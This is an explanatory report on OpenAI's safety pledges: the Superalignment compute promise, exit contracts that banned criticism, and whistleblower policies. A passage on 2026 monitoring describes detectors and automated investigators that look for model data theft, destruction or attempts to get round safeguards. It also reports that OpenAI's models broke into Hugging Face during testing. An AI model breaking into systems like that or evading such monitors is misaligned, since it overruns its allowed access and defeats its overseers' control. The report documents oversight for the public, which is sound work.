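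According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an entry in a live blog of the trial in Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had a safety systems team that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations. Under Kwon's wording, compute used by any of these teams can count toward the 20 percent. Under the 2023 wording, the alignment team has the clearest claim to it and most of the others have little or none. The wider definition covers about eight times as many people as the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when it ended, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI had grown a good deal by 2026.

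### What the Superalignment team received

Most of what the public knows about whether OpenAI delivered the promised compute comes from two news reports, published almost two years apart. Both rely heavily on unnamed sources and cover the Superalignment team, not the whole company.

Kahn's half a dozen sources agreed in May 2024 that the team's quarterly compute budget had never come close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budgets, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions, and OpenAI did not comment.

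In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. One source told Kahn that the chip shortage resulting from these refusals had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike also complained publicly about "struggling for compute," and five of the sources supported him.

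The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. If the shortage began with the failed dismissal, the obvious explanation is that the team lost the protection of Sutskever, who the sources said was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If the shortage was there from the beginning, OpenAI may never have planned to deliver compute at the pace the team expected.

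Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the team's actual resources in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

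Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike, speaking on the record, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". According to the same article, Altman first talked of endowing a prize for alignment research, then switched to the idea of an in-house team in the spring of 2023. The promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which would put the total from which the 20 percent was drawn at more than five billion.

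The claim that the team received only a small share of OpenAI's compute is about as well established as unnamed sources can make it. The four people who spoke in 2026 may include some of the six who spoke in 2024, so there may be fewer than ten sources in all. Most of them presumably cared about the project, which may have biased their accounts of its defeat. But Kahn's sources took a risk in talking, since some feared for their jobs or equity, and they gave details specific enough for OpenAI to refute with a single figure, which it has not published.

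Whether OpenAI broke its promise to the team depends on the schedule for providing the compute. In the worked example, the slowest even schedule would have given superintelligence alignment 5 percent of the fleet in the first year, well above the team's one or two percent. If the fleet had already doubled by early 2024, the team's share would have equaled two to four percent of the July 2023 chips, which is still too little. OpenAI was therefore behind on any even schedule, unless other teams were doing a good deal of superintelligence alignment, which none of the reporting describes. The low early share would have been consistent with the promise if OpenAI had scheduled most of the compute for later years.

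Suppose OpenAI gave superintelligence alignment a steady 1.5 percent of a fleet that doubled every year. Over four years this would come to 0.225 C-years, slightly more than the 0.2 that the smallest reading of the pledge requires. The small share that the researchers complained about could therefore have satisfied that reading if OpenAI had kept it up. Providing old chips would not in itself break the pledge either, because the pledge covers a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which will mostly be its oldest hardware by 2027.

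Murati's reported remark is harder to reconcile with a plan to deliver most of the compute in 2026 and 2027. Under such a plan, she would naturally have told Leike that his team should wait. Instead she apparently told him that the figure had never been realistic. Kahn's source mentioned back-loading only as one possible reading of the promise, whose schedule OpenAI had never explained to the team. The account of Murati's remark is secondhand, but together these reports suggest that back-loading is a defence someone could construct afterwards rather than a plan OpenAI was following at the time.

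Mowshowitz goes further and heads his discussion "Superalignment Was Always Fake". That is too strong, since the team existed, recruited people and published research, and OpenAI did give it some chips. He is more convincing when he argues that OpenAI got something of value for its promise. Researchers joined or stayed because of it, and the announcement was partly a job advertisement that ended with an invitation to apply. Technically fulfilling the promise by 2027 would not help the people who acted on it in 2023.

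### The lack of any accounting since 2024

The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge. Kwon affirmed the pledge, so he did not have to give a percentage, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement was still on its website in September 2026, with no correction, no note that the team no longer exists and no account of the compute. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry from a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, shows an OpenAI safety page on 12 May 2026 saying that the company had set up a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the team's problem. If the page was live that day, OpenAI was still advertising a team it had disbanded two years earlier, with a fourth version of the pledge that doesn't say at what date the compute was to be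 measured. This is weak evidence, because ConductAtlas gives the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, as its source and may have recorded an out-of-date copy.

OpenAI's newer publications discuss safety in terms other than compute. In August 2026 it said it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research" but gave no amount. The headings of *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 overview, cover containing models during research, monitoring models used internally, protection after release, and handling incidents. None of the headings concerns compute set aside for safety, and OpenAI's description of its embedded assessors' work does not mention the subject either.

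The trial of Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026 was the best chance so far to get an answer under oath. Several people who knew about the pledge testified, but nobody appears to have asked them about it, judging by press coverage. Sutskever said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of its research. Neither statement includes a compute figure.

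Rosie Campbell came closest. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI until the company dissolved it, too, in 2024. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified on 7 May that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that kind of work. OpenAI's lawyers then asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The lawyers seem to have wanted to show why OpenAI had to raise so much money. A natural next question would have been how much of that compute had gone to safety, but it would have suited Musk's side.

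The judge may have discouraged such questions. According to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*, she refused to let the AI researcher Stuart Russell discuss the risk of human extinction, as Musk's lawyers wanted, and told them that the case was about breach of charitable trust and was "not a trial on the safety of AI". The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict does not resolve anything about the compute pledge, because neither side put it to the jury.

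Outsiders can currently check very little beyond the wording of the pledge. For a useful accounting, OpenAI would need to disclose only how much compute it had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts toward the pledge, and how much compute they have used so far. It could report compute in a unit that adjusts for the greater speed of newer chips. If the exact numbers are commercially sensitive, an outside auditor could check them and publish only the percentage.

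### The 20 percent figure for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published a safety figure of 20 percent. The figure measures something different from what OpenAI had pledged, though it is easy to mistake for a late report on the pledge.

The figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company issued after its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had expanded the software that monitors its most capable models as they work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more compute. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for data theft, destructive acts or attempts to get round safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the activity if they can't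 rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". *Inference* means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting it through training. The two overlap because in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, the model has to produce many attempts before the company can reward the good ones. The 20% is measured against the compute used for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and, since 7 August, for all use of Astra with tools. It does not count the compute used for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

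Suppose, again for illustration, that monitored inference makes up a tenth of OpenAI's compute use. Monitoring would then take 2 percent of the company's compute. Even if OpenAI ran only monitored inference, the share would be about 17 percent, still less than a fifth, because the monitors would add 20 units to every 100 and so use 20 out of 120. The real share is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out, the company did not say how much of its total compute it now monitors.

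eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly gave the monitoring overhead relative to the monitored work, but in the next sentence described it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

The monitoring figure is also an estimate of the compute required, not a commitment. It applies to current jobs, while the pledge applies to a stock of compute from July 2023. If OpenAI could monitor its models equally well with half the compute, the figure would fall to 10 percent, which would be an improvement, but halving the pledged share would break the pledge.

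The August announcement contains one sign that safety research has gained priority. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped many research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it said it was moving "safety and alignment workloads" first. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips. Being moved first is a better position than the one Leike described, but it does not mean that safety research gets more compute.

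The monitoring could clearly count towards the pledge under Kwon's wording, since it is a safety effort within the company. Whether it could count under the 2023 wording is arguable. Watching a model for signs that it is working against its overseers is closely related to alignment, and OpenAI had expected some teams to contribute by scaling methods up to deployment. But routine surveillance of models already in use is very different from the basic research that the announcement described.

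The answer could decide whether OpenAI meets the July 2027 deadline. In the worked example, the fleet reaches 8C in the fourth year. If monitored inference took up an eighth of that fleet, it would occupy C chips, and monitoring it would need another 0.2C. Over a full year, that monitoring would use 0.2 C-years, enough to meet the pledge on its smallest reading without any chips going to new research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether monitored inference actually takes up more or less than an eighth of the fleet.

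## Non-disparagement terms and employees' equity

Outsiders can check OpenAI's promise about non-disparagement agreements more closely than its compute pledge because former employees leaked the contracts. Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and published the documents on 22 May. The senators cited both articles in their letter to Altman.

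### How the exit contract worked

OpenAI employees held their equity as units through a holding company called Aestas. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for these units. A quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, in a form acceptable to the company, or their units, including vested ones, would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". A release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue over past events, and a new recruit could not have learned from the clause that OpenAI's version also banned criticism.

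Employees learned of the terms when they resigned. OpenAI sent them a letter repeating the 60-day condition, along with the release, a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs (OpenAI, 2024). In paragraph 14, the departing employee promised not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" OpenAI's reputation. Disparaging statements can be true, so the ban covered accurate criticism. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, and it had no end date.

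In paragraph 10, departing employees promised to keep the contract's terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people talked. Piper (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach. Former staff could not explain their silence, so outsiders could easily assume that they had no complaints, and current employees had no warning of what they would have to sign. The contract did make exceptions for contact with government agencies, a subject on which whistleblowers later complained to the SEC.

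In return for signing, departing employees kept their vested units and received nothing else, so OpenAI was buying their silence with pay they had already earned. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could still take the units back and claim damages and legal costs if it proved a breach.

The deadlines made the contract harder to resist. The equity agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. Vox found that OpenAI pushed back when people asked for more time to consult a lawyer. A company representative told one employee, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

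Most people signed. Staff at companies like OpenAI often get most of their expected pay as equity, and OpenAI was worth about $80 billion by then, so early employees could have millions of dollars at stake. Anyone who refused risked losing that money immediately to keep the right to make criticisms they might never want to make. Even contented employees had good reason to sign, and unhappy ones had a week to decide whether the freedom to criticize the company was worth the risk.

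Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so by refusing he kept the right to voice opinions but not to reveal secrets. His refusal shows that someone who had thought hard about the threat believed it was real, but not that OpenAI would have carried it out. Within a week of Piper's first article, the company told former staff that it had never cancelled any vested units, whether or not they had signed, which would mean that Kokotajlo kept his equity.

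### What Altman knew

In OpenAI's first response, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Yet in its letter to departing employees that year, OpenAI told them they were "required to sign" within 60 days to keep their units.

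Altman apologised on X on 18 May, writing that the provision should never have been in any of OpenAI's documents and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In an internal message that Vox obtained, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. It is unclear whether the emails pressing people to sign came before or after the team noticed it.

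Signatures on the leaked documents made Kwon's and Altman's accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter to departing employees. Altman was the only person who signed the equity agreement of 10 April 2023, which contained the cancellation clause. Vox asked OpenAI how the clause got there without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer.

Gizmodo concluded from the leak that Altman did know about the threat to equity, which is slightly more than the documents prove. His signature proves that he approved the equity agreement, but chief executives often sign long contracts drafted by lawyers, and the cancellation clause is on page 51. The ban on criticism is not in that agreement, so he could have signed it without knowing what departing staff had to accept. But the threat to equity, which he had denied knowing about, was in the document he signed. At the least, he was responsible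 for a text that he had every opportunity to read.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger accusation in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. According to Fortune (2025), he declared in it that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement". By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

### The notices to former staff

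Altman's apology dealt with equity and left the ban on criticism in place. He offered to fix the old agreements for anyone who contacted him, so a former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI would first have had to approach its chief executive. On 22 May the company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It notified former employees the next day, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority of past employees". It also notified current staff.

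OpenAI's emails to former employees differed in wording. In comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post about who might still be under the ban, one former employee quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another quoted one in which it was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". The second email gave up OpenAI's right to enforce those provisions, while the first stated only an intention, which OpenAI could change.

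OpenAI emailed Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR, to say that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms of her exit contract, though not from the whole contract. It added that it did not intend to enforce such terms in other documents she had signed. She questioned the email's legal status, because the contract required amendments to be in writing and signed by both parties. This flaw is probably minor, because a court or arbitrator would be unlikely to help OpenAI punish someone for relying on its written assurance, particularly after the company had repeated that assurance in public and to the Senate. Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

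OpenAI released one former employee from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement. This person had worked there in 2017, before the company issued equity. They wrote to the human resources department for permission to talk about the agreement and received it.

The post listed over 500 people who might have signed non-disparagement terms, only five of whom had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. It suggested that the company had not written to everyone. It expressed particular concern about former staff whose jobs now involved evaluating AI companies, for example at Apollo Research or the US AI Safety Institute.

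The five are weak evidence of a cover-up, since most people who get such an email have no reason to announce it. The 500 were former employees who could be identified, whether or not they were known to have signed, and several had never signed. Piper had spoken to many former staff before and after the release, and she was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely. She said people who signed before 2019 did not always receive an email but could get a release by asking.

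Less is known about a second notice, which OpenAI sent in July. Kwon told the senators that the May and July notices had confirmed that the company would not cancel vested equity, "regardless of any agreements" people had signed, and that the company had "updated our relevant documents accordingly". If OpenAI rewrote the cancellation clause in the equity agreement, it fixed the source of the threat, but it does not appear to have published the new text.

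### The exception for mutual agreements

In its reply letter of 31 July 2024, OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except in specific cases of a mutual agreement, as NDTV reported. The pledge also covered agreements with an end date, although the senators had asked only about permanent ones. The next day, Altman made a stronger claim, writing that OpenAI had "voided" the terms (quoted in Press Herald, 2024), which would leave it nothing to enforce.

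In a mutual agreement, both sides promise not to criticise each other. Only the employee made that promise in OpenAI's standard release, so the exception for mutual agreements does not affect anyone who signed only the standard form. It applies to people with enough bargaining power to get a promise from OpenAI in return. Piper said that Sutskever was one of them and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, probably were too.

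There is a fair reason for the exception. Someone who negotiated a mutual agreement may value OpenAI's silence about them, and the company should not be able to cancel its own promise because the employee's promise has become embarrassing. But OpenAI could have released these people while keeping its own promise, or offered to end the agreements by consent, and it does not seem to have done either. There may be few of them, but some know more than almost anyone about how the company made its early safety decisions.

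Sutskever's testimony against Altman in 2026 is weak evidence that he is free to speak outside court. The standard contract allowed people to comply with court orders, and a mutual non-disparagement agreement would almost certainly do the same. Under either, he could testify that Altman had lied and still be in breach if he wrote the same thing in a newspaper.

OpenAI has not said how many people the exception covers. Bloomberg's "majority" implies that it covers fewer than half of former staff, but the number is probably far lower because the one-sided form was standard. If the mutual agreements are also secret, the people who signed them cannot say so publicly.

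The exception also has no cut-off date. If OpenAI promised in a future exit contract not to criticize the departing employee, the ban on criticism in that contract would be mutual and enforceable. There is no sign that it has done this.

### Keeping equity and being able to sell it

In question 3, the senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep critics out of tender offers. Kwon replied that the company had never cancelled vested equity, which is a separate issue from who can take part in tender offers.

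Vox's documents show that OpenAI had already used the difference between owning equity and being able to sell it. After one departing employee refused the first exit agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped telling him that he could lose his units. It told him instead that without signing he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept every unit, so Altman's statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" would still have been true. But he would have had no way to turn the units into money, because the equity agreement barred him from transferring them without the company's consent and let OpenAI decide who could take part in a tender offer.

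OpenAI had held three tender offers by March 2024, and former staff got worse terms in them, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The company changed several rules that June, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported.

| Rule | Before June 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could sell | In at least two rounds, $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff | The same limit for both |
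| Order of sale | Former staff usually sold months after current staff | Current staff have priority if there are too few buyers |
| Former staff working for competitors | Separate direct sales outside the tender offer | Included with other former staff |
| Forced sale of a leaver's units at "fair market value" | OpenAI could require it at any time | OpenAI will not enforce it |
| Choice of who may take part | OpenAI's | No change announced |

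Under the old limits, a current employee with $8 million of vested units could sell them all in one round, while a former employee with the same holding, limited to $2 million a round, would need four. OpenAI had taken almost three years to hold three rounds. Employees also worried about the company's power to force a sale. When they received units, staff had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities, and some feared that OpenAI could use that figure to take their equity for nothing. The company said it had never done so.

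OpenAI said it treated competitors' staff separately because the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft. That is a reasonable ground for treating a rival's employees separately, but it doesn't explain why a retired former employee could sell only a fifth as much as a current one. A spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible staff had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". If so, OpenAI had never carried out its threat, although OpenAI itself decided who was eligible.

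OpenAI made the June changes a month before the senators wrote, so Kwon had a fairly good answer to question 3 but did not use it, possibly because the senators wanted the provision removed and the company had only changed how it behaved. To answer fully, Kwon would have had to give up OpenAI's power to choose who could sell or admit that OpenAI was keeping it.

OpenAI has since treated former staff better. In December 2024, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity from about 400 current and former employees (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*). Each could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had founded Anthropic, a rival company, also appeared to qualify.

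OpenAI still gave current staff priority. The eligible equity was worth $2 billion in total, so if everyone had tried to sell, SoftBank's money would have fallen $400 million short. Former employees would have borne the whole shortfall, because OpenAI had guaranteed that current ones could sell their full $10 million. Former employees could count on selling only $2 million, their old limit.

Later rounds were larger. Fortune (2025) reported in August that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares to investors. A year later, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. OpenAI had once let only current employees donate equity to charity. It later extended this to former staff with eligible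 shares, as Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* noted. The change came late for Barnes, who had pledged in 2021 to donate 80 percent of her equity but was not allowed to and eventually sold it.

There are no known reports of OpenAI excluding a critic from these sales. But former staff take part under a company policy that OpenAI could change, and the senators had asked for a firmer commitment. If OpenAI goes public, most of the problem will disappear, because staff will be able to sell their shares on the stock market, usually after a waiting period. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but later that month it was reportedly considering a delay.

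### Has OpenAI kept the pledge?

On the available evidence, OpenAI has kept its pledge on non-disparagement terms. Former employees have criticised the company often and by name since May 2024, and there is no public report of OpenAI trying to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against any of them.

Some of the best-known criticism is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI's release freed former employees to speak. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*), but he had never signed the exit contract, so he would have been free to say this without any release. The twelve former employees who filed the brief in April 2025 are better evidence, because most leavers had signed and it is unlikely that all twelve had refused. Later that month nine former employees joined an open letter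 urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman, 2025). Court filings and appeals to state officials might have had some legal protection even under the old contract. Such protection is less likely for Leike's remark to The New Yorker in 2026 that the compute pledge had been a good retention tool, or for the open letter by the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that year.

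The lack of reported enforcement is some evidence, but not proof, that OpenAI never enforced the terms. The old contract sent most disputes to private arbitration, so a case could have gone unnoticed. But it also let people disclose the agreement to defend themselves, and a former employee whom OpenAI pursued for criticising the company would have had good reason to tell a reporter.

Nobody appears to have published an exit contract from 2025 or 2026, so the main evidence that OpenAI removed the clause from new contracts is its own statement. Many people have left since then, some of them angry, and reporters know to ask about the clause, so somebody would probably have spoken up by now if it had returned to the standard contract.

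The effect of the release is harder to judge. Barnes said that the risk of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. In her experience, other things did more to keep researchers quiet, including confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over collaborators and former colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI's notices left the confidentiality agreements in force, so former staff may now criticize the company but often cannot reveal what they saw there.

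## Channels and protection for employees who raise concerns

OpenAI's notices of May 2024 let former staff criticise the company in public. Whether current employees could report a danger without losing their jobs depended instead on the company's contracts and internal rules, and on how far the law would protect them.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's staff agreements. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler asking for an investigation. The Washington Post obtained a copy of the letter from Senator Grassley's office and reported on it on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

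The SEC has no special authority over AI. The complaint relied on an SEC rule made under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. A contract's wording can break the rule even if the company never enforces the contract. Although OpenAI was unlisted, securities law applied to it because it sold equity to investors and gave equity to staff as pay.

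The letter listed four faults in the agreements:

- non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep the agreements themselves secret
- a waiver of the payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers

The waiver mattered because the SEC pays people whose tips lead to a successful case, and without that money, employees have less reason to risk their careers by reporting. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that the lawyers also thought the contracts might violate two other laws, including the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime.

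The exit contract Vox had published allowed contact with government agencies, so the complaint may have concerned other agreements, or exceptions the lawyers thought too narrow. The whistleblowers gave the SEC the contracts as exhibits, but the exhibits do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the Vox documents.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms", Whistleblower Network News reported. These changes dealt with one of the four faults. The lawyers argued that fixes would not settle the matter, because in 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality form that KBR had agreed to fix.

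Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. No enforcement action over the agreements is publicly known. That is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, since the SEC generally investigates in private and can drop a case without announcing it.

### Why most worries about AI fell outside the law

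Even a complete victory at the SEC would have protected only reports about securities violations. An employee who thought a week was too short to test GPT-4o would have had nothing to report to the SEC unless OpenAI had misled investors about the testing.

Other laws had similar limits. The United States has no single whistleblower law, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). One federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they are government employees. Protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception. In most states, an employee's report of a reckless but lawful test was therefore not a *protected disclosure*,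 meaning a report that the law forbids an employer to punish.

Staff who raised the problem inside the company first could be worse off. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only to their employer, as AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes. AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative), a non-profit that advises AI company insiders, also cites research by Kohn and others that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Part of the reason may be that most people go to their boss first, but the figure still gives employees reason to be wary of internal channels.

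### The Integrity Line and two more letters from Congress

OpenAI's main answer to the senators was its Integrity Line, a 24-hour service through which staff can raise concerns anonymously. Kwon told them that the company had introduced it in March 2024, while a later summary by OpenAI (2026) gives the date as April. Both dates precede the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, so OpenAI did not create the line in response to the senators. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI had already cited the line in June in its response to the "Right to Warn" letter. The signers who still worked at OpenAI presumably knew about the line, but they asked for something stronger.

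Senator Grassley still wanted information from OpenAI after Kwon's reply. His staff had asked the company for records on 19 and 29 July, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) sent written questions, due by 15 August. He asked for copies of any rewritten agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Even one such request would have supported the claim that staff thought they needed the company's consent.

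In a letter a week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked how OpenAI had told staff about the Integrity Line, how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it (Senator Warren's office, 2024). They also requested every version of the employee handbook since January 2022. Kwon had cited the handbook as proof that staff could report to any government agency, so they asked which document would prevail if it conflicted with an employment agreement. That question matters because an employer can usually rewrite a handbook on its own, while employees have to sign the agreement.

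OpenAI had until 22 August to reply. Neither the company nor the lawmakers appear to have published any answers to the two letters. Outsiders therefore do not know how often staff use the Integrity Line, and cannot tell whether staff trust it or are afraid to use it.

### What the Raising Concerns Policy allows

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. The policy was three pages long at first (OpenAI, 2024) and grew to thirteen pages in the revision of 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

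| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety matters that staff can report | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Main office for reports | Legal, HR and unnamed "dedicated functions" | Compliance, which also runs the Integrity Line |
| Feedback on reports of misconduct | Possible, case by case | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days |
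| When the board's Audit Committee hears | "Certain categories" go directly to it | OpenAI "may" notify it, depending on how serious the allegations are |
| Anonymous reports | Staff must not try to identify the person | OpenAI has no access to metadata that would identify the person |

Most of the changes favour employees. But the wording on the Audit Committee is looser than before, and OpenAI replaced a ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters with a description of what its software can access. An employee who could be identified by their writing style or subject might have preferred the ban.

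OpenAI now handles misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. Misconduct covers breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies. After checking for conflicts of interest, OpenAI assigns each misconduct report to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigators gather documents and interview people, decide whether anyone broke a rule, and then agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager.

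An AI safety concern might be about a gap in testing, a weak safeguard or a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss these concerns in the normal course of work and to go to Compliance or the Integrity Line if that fails. Compliance then consults subject experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" acted on "sufficient information". It can conclude that the right people have already dealt with the concern, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The deadlines in the table apply to misconduct, not to safety concerns.

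This process might not have helped the employees who objected to the single week of tests on GPT-4o. Leaders had set the launch date themselves and knew how short the testing was. Compliance could have closed the matter because the right people had made an informed decision, without anyone judging whether a week was enough. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since compliance officers are badly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question. The process is useful mainly when a warning has not reached the people in charge, and much less so when they have heard it and disagree.

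OpenAI says staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. It mentions the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". By contrast, the whistleblowers had told the SEC that staff needed OpenAI's consent to report outside the company.

Staff may not take trade secrets to anyone else. In its summary of the policy, OpenAI justifies this restriction by citing its technology's importance to national security, but accepts that the right to make protected disclosures overrides it. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct that colleagues should report. Unlike staff in San Francisco, those in EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees may have protection under European law if they go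 public after an official report has produced no action, or when they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent.

### How the policy compares with the "Right to Warn" demands

OpenAI's channels meet only part of the letter's demand for an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Staff can report anonymously, but a report reaches the board only if Compliance or senior staff send it there. Anyone can report to regulators. Staff have no independent organisation to which they may take confidential information.

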